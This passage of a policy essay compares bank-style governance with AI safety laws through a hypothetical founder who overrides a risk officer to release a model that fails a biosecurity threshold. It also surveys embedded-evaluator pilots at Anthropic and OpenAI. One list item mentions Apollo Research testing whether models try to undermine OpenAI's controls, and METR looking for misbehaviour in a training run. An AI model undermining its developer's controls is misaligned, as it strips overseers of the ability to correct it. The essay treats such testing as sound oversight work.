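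A company can loosen a voluntary commitment of this kind when it becomes inconvenient, just as a bank's board can raise the bank's own lending limits. Anthropic at least made its change in public, so critics could respond. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's October filing that the company will not slow development of the most advanced models unless the rest of the industry does too.

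## Which bank checks would work on a founder-controlled AI developer

Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause because the commitment was self-imposed. A bank's owner also faces rules she cannot change and supervisors who can act against her. Comparing one decision under the AI rules of late 2026 and then under bank rules helps show what bank-style rules might add at an AI developer.

Suppose the founder of a listed developer in California is its chief executive and holds 60 percent of the votes but only 15 percent of the shares. The company's published safety framework allows it to release a model only if the model's safeguards block 99 percent of attempts to get help with biological weapons. In tests of a new model, the safeguards block 96 percent, so four times as many attempts would succeed as the framework permits. The risk officer wants two more months to improve the safeguards.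 A competitor is about to release a similar model, and the founder wants hers out in two weeks.

### The release under AI rules

California law does not require a founder-controlled AI developer to have a risk officer or a risk committee. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework has to describe their "internal governance practices", but the act does not specify what those practices must be.

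The founder has two ways to release the model on time. She can ignore the framework, and the state's attorney general can then seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If the model brings in $10 million a day, less than three hours of revenue would cover that. Or she can lower the threshold to 95 percent. SB 53 gives the company 30 days to publish the change and a justification, so it can release the model before publishing either.

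California's SB 53 would make it harder for the founder to hide test results. The law requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and bars it from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The risk officer can also report concerns to the attorney general, but SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general the power to stop a release.

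Other states' laws would add little in those two weeks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the same frameworks and release reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028, and an auditor probably wouldn't criticise this release until months afterwards.

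The European Union has stronger powers if the founder also wants to sell the model there. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A founder would take such a fine seriously, but the Commission would probably still be gathering evidence when the model was released.

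### The same release under bank rules

The bank rules in this table come from several countries, and no country has all of them.

| Step | AI rules, late 2026 | Bank rules | Could the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer objects | The company decides who hears it | The officer takes it to the risk committee | Only if the committee persuades the founder |
| The board considers it | The founder may not have to ask the board | The board can approve an exception, on the record | Rarely, since she elected the board |
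| She tries to replace directors who resist | She has 60 percent of the votes | She can cast only 26 percent, as in India | Yes, if other shareholders object |
| She tries to dismiss the officer | Illegal if it is retaliation for a protected report | The board must approve and tell the supervisor why | Perhaps, because it alerts the supervisor |
| Outsiders learn of the test | At release, or earlier if the officer reports it | Inspectors can read it beforehand | Yes, if they act in time |
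| An authority responds | With a fine | With an order, a suspension of her votes or the loss of the licence | Yes |

A risk committee and a protected risk officer would slow the decision and improve its documentation, but the founder would still get her way if the directors were loyal to her. The outcome is more likely to change if someone outside her control has both the test results and the power to act on them.

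Even then, two weeks is a short time. The supervisors of Banco Espírito Santo and Banco Master knew of serious trouble for months before they removed the people in charge. A supervisor that took months to act on an AI developer would be deciding whether to withdraw a model that millions of people already used.

### Directors the founder cannot remove

No American AI law requires a developer to have a director whom the founder did not choose. The closest equivalents are Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation, but no single founder controls either company. Meta and SpaceX have no similar body.

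SB 53 requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses the founder of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with her. An independent director could learn about the 96 percent result this way, though perhaps ten weeks after the release.

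Directors with real power may also not use it. The group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early warning signs that the OpenAI Foundation is not overseeing safety closely enough, even though safety decisions are the area where the Foundation kept full control. The group campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, so it is not neutral, but its complaint matches a familiar problem at banks, where a committee can request very little information despite having the right to see everything.

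### A risk officer who can report outside the company

This bank check has the best American counterpart. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. OpenAI also recognises employees' right to report to government agencies in its *Raising Concerns Policy*.

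The protection applies only if the officer has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that it poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Releasing the model in breach of the framework would break the act, so the officer could report it. If the founder lowers the threshold first, there may be no breach to report, and the officer has to rely on the danger itself, which is harder to show.

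SB 53 does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected disclosures, although Korbak says contact with METR was at issue in his dismissal from OpenAI. Legislators who want evaluators to hear bad news would need to protect the people who tell them.

Another bank safeguard works even if the chief risk officer is afraid to speak up. An Indian bank must tell its regulator when the officer leaves early. None of the three state laws appears to require this of an AI developer, although the rule would be easy to copy.

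### Dealings with the founder's other companies

AI laws contain nothing like the limit on a bank's loans to its owner. Company law and stock-exchange rules restrict some dealings with a controlling shareholder, but they protect other shareholders from unfair prices and do not cover safety.

A founder with several companies could give one of them early access to a model, or move the work to a company with fewer safety staff. SB 53 counts the revenue of companies under common control when deciding whether a developer is large, so a founder could not avoid the act by splitting up the business. But the act requires a release report when a developer makes a model available to a "third party". If the founder's other company is not a third party, sharing the model with it might count as internal use. The developer would then have to send the state only periodic summaries of its assessments.

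Limits on dealings with the owner seem less urgent at an AI developer than at a bank. Loans to an owner can drain a bank's funds, while most AI releases that worry safety staff go to ordinary customers. A developer could still usefully treat any company its founder controls as an outside customer and require the same tests before giving it access.

### A fitness test for founders

New York and Illinois ask who owns a developer but do not assess whether the owner is suitable. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a private developer must list everyone with an interest of 5 percent or more, while a listed company must name only those with 50 percent or more. If "interest" means a share of the equity, a listed company might not have to name the founder in the example, who has 60 percent of the votes but 15 percent of the shares. Mark Zuckerberg, who has most of Meta's votes but a small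 part of its shares, is in a similar position. Investors can find these figures in stock-market filings anyway, so the gap matters more for what it suggests about lawmakers' intentions than for the information it leaves out.

New York could build on this because the office that will administer the RAISE Act is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and has long assessed their owners. Davis Polk notes that the attorney general will also enforce some of the act's obligations.

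But a fitness test is usually triggered when someone buys a large stake, and a founder starts with one. An AI test would need another trigger, such as the developer's annual revenue passing $500 million. It is also unclear what the test would examine. A criminal record or hidden debts would be easy to assess, but the founder in the example has neither. Her fault is that she is willing to accept a 96 percent result. A government that could declare a founder unfit for poor judgement could also use that power against a political opponent. The case for this check is weaker than for most of the others.

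### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors and committed the company to giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

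Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators should work inside AI companies. Outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before its release, but a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. Testing the model alone also cannot show how good the company's monitoring is or how well it responds to warnings. The argument is persuasive, and bank supervisors read loan files and committee minutes instead of relying on published accounts for a similar reason.

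METR's first results show how far its work is comparable to a bank supervisor's. METR spent eleven weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

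A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to provide the unredacted report because the omitted information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding this information makes METR's work hard for others to verify. A bank's supervisor sees confidential files that parliaments usually do not, but Anthropic has no supervisor who could check whether the redactions were reasonable.

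OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November it agreed to pilot assessments by four organisations:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the company's controls, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.
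- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot's terms fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge.

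Some of the terms are good, such as those that let Apollo publish its limitations and stop OpenAI from requesting a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which would matter a great deal in a dispute. If a risk officer told Apollo that the chief executive had overruled her, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep her account out of the report by declining to confirm it, and Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined.

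Gyges (2026) is the harshest critic of the comparison with banks, and argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR is small, shares an office building with staff of AI companies, and has acknowledged strong social ties to some of them. The strongest objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. An evaluator inside the founder's company would see the 96 percent result in time but could not stop the release, and the founder could end the arrangement afterwards. Gyges also suspects an attempt to evade oversight, which seems too harsh given that the access has already produced findings nobody outside had before.

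Public inspectors would fix the problem of authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. Developers could pay for them, as New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its law from January 2027. Fifty inspectors at $400,000 each would cost five developers $4 million apiece. Finding fifty people with the right skills who do not want to work for the developers would be much harder.

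### A licence that the state can withdraw

New York's law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses and owners. Although the requirement resembles a licensing rule, the state cannot refuse a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A developer that never files one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

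According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI itself once advocated licences for powerful models. Lawmakers then moved towards published safety frameworks, which are easier to pass than licensing but also easier for developers to ignore.

Congress is considering stronger measures. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It grew out of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have the federal government license the auditors (DLA Piper, 2026) and would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

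Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares it with two competing proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by early December 2026.

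Requiring a regulator to approve each model would probably suit AI better than licensing the whole company. A regulator would hesitate to take a step as drastic as closing a developer, as Brazil's central bank did with Banco Master, but holding back one model for two months is a proportionate response to a poor test. The founder could not avoid the delay by lowering her own threshold. However, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that a check before release is only as strong as the agency's staff, who would have to keep pace with every new model. If they fell behind, they would either delay safe models or approve risky ones without examining them.

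### How AI risk differs from bank risk

A bank's deposit insurer has money at stake, so it has a reason to complain early, as Brazil's did about Banco Master. Nobody has agreed in advance to pay for the harm an AI model might cause, so no comparable organisation has the same reason to complain about an AI developer.

Limited liability still rewards risk in much the same way. Suppose the founder's company is worth $300 billion and would earn an extra $2 billion by releasing the model now. If the model contributes to a disaster that causes $1 trillion in harm, the company can pay only $300 billion.

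| Chance of disaster | Company's gain | Company's expected loss | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2 billion | $0.3 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.4% | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | $4 billion |
| 1% | $2 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion |

If the chance of harm is 0.4 percent, an owner who cares only about money releases the model, even though the expected harm is twice the gain. The founder, who owns 15 percent of the shares, expects to gain $300 million and lose $180 million, so she makes the same choice as a sole owner.

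Capital requirements reduce this temptation at banks. But if the chance of disaster is 0.4 percent, this company would need at least $500 billion at stake before delay became the better choice. That is $200 billion more than the company is worth, and no insurer or shareholder is likely to provide the difference. Liability for severe harms would help with smaller disasters, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that lawmakers would first have to turn the principle into a workable standard.

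The bigger difference is that nobody knows whether a release has a 0.1 or a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. If a bank makes ten loans over its risk officer's objections, each with a 30 percent chance of default, at least one will almost certainly default, and the board can see that the officer had reason to object. If an AI developer makes ten releases over its risk officer's objections, each with a 0.4 percent chance of disaster, there is a 96 percent chance that no disaster happens and the founder seems to have been right all ten times.

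Reports of smaller incidents could provide some of the missing evidence. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from 2027 the state will publish anonymised totals each year. But most of the definitions of such an incident require an actual injury, death or catastrophe, so a near miss that a bank would record as a breached limit usually would not count.

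### Proposals to copy banks' risk governance

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, made the most direct proposals. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) adapts the model banks use, with research and product teams replacing loan officers and traders. The main benefits would be fewer gaps in responsibility and a board that can oversee management properly.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) concentrates on the third line, the internal auditors, who would report to the board, stay independent of senior management and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, costs money and depends on auditors who are able and willing to find fault, and that there is little empirical evidence that it works. A founder-controlled company has a further problem, because the founder controls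 the board that the auditors report to.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) is a broader plan that also borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It combines clear lines of responsibility with numerical risk thresholds. A risk officer could defend an objection more easily by pointing to a breached threshold than by citing a general worry. The thresholds work only if the founder cannot change them on her own.

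The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI already contains many of these checks. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to assigning responsibility for oversight, risk management, monitoring and assurance. One way to satisfy the code is to have a board risk committee, an internal audit function and an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not also responsible for research or product development. Jared Kaplan's two posts at Anthropic would not meet that requirement for a separate executive. The code is therefore closer to the Basel guidance than any American AI law is. OpenAI has written a single *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover both the EU's rules and California's.

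Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI signed it, as CIO Dive notes, and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. Meta must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but it can choose other ways to do so. Like the Basel guidance, the code does little about an owner who selects the board.

The most serious objection to all these proposals is that a founder can adopt the structures without giving up any power. When American law required medium-sized banks to create risk committees, researchers found little detectable effect on risk, even though those banks had strong supervisors. An AI developer could appoint a risk officer, hold monthly committee meetings and publish an audit, and still release every model on the founder's schedule.

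One answer to this objection appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The version that the state Senate passed requires the auditor to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for safety. Studies of bank risk officers have failed to measure empowerment, but a diligent auditor could count the releases that the officer opposed and find out how many went ahead. However, the developer hires and pays the auditor, and although the payment cannot depend on the findings, a founder can choose a different auditor the next year.

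### When the founder wants to go slower than investors

The bank rules rest on the assumption that the owner is the person most likely to want too much risk. An AI founder may have aims other than profit, and these can lead her to take more risk or less. A founder who believes that the world is safer if her company develops advanced AI first may release a risky model even when it loses money. Fines and liability would have less effect on her than on an ordinary investor. Another founder may want to delay a profitable model, and her votes protect her from shareholders who want it released.

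Amodei has publicly called for developers to slow down together and, according to White, for a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. But Anthropic also dropped its own commitment to pause, so his example supports both hopes and doubts about founders who promise caution. A founder could well be sincere, though, and if a cap on votes passed control of her company to fund managers who compare it with competitors every quarter, the company would probably release models sooner.

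This objection is strong against caps on votes and directors elected by outside shareholders, but much weaker against checks that can only delay a release. A regulator that can block a model, or a safety committee like the OpenAI Foundation's, cannot order a cautious founder to hurry. She can still wait two months when the tests are good, but either body can stop her from releasing the model at 96 percent.
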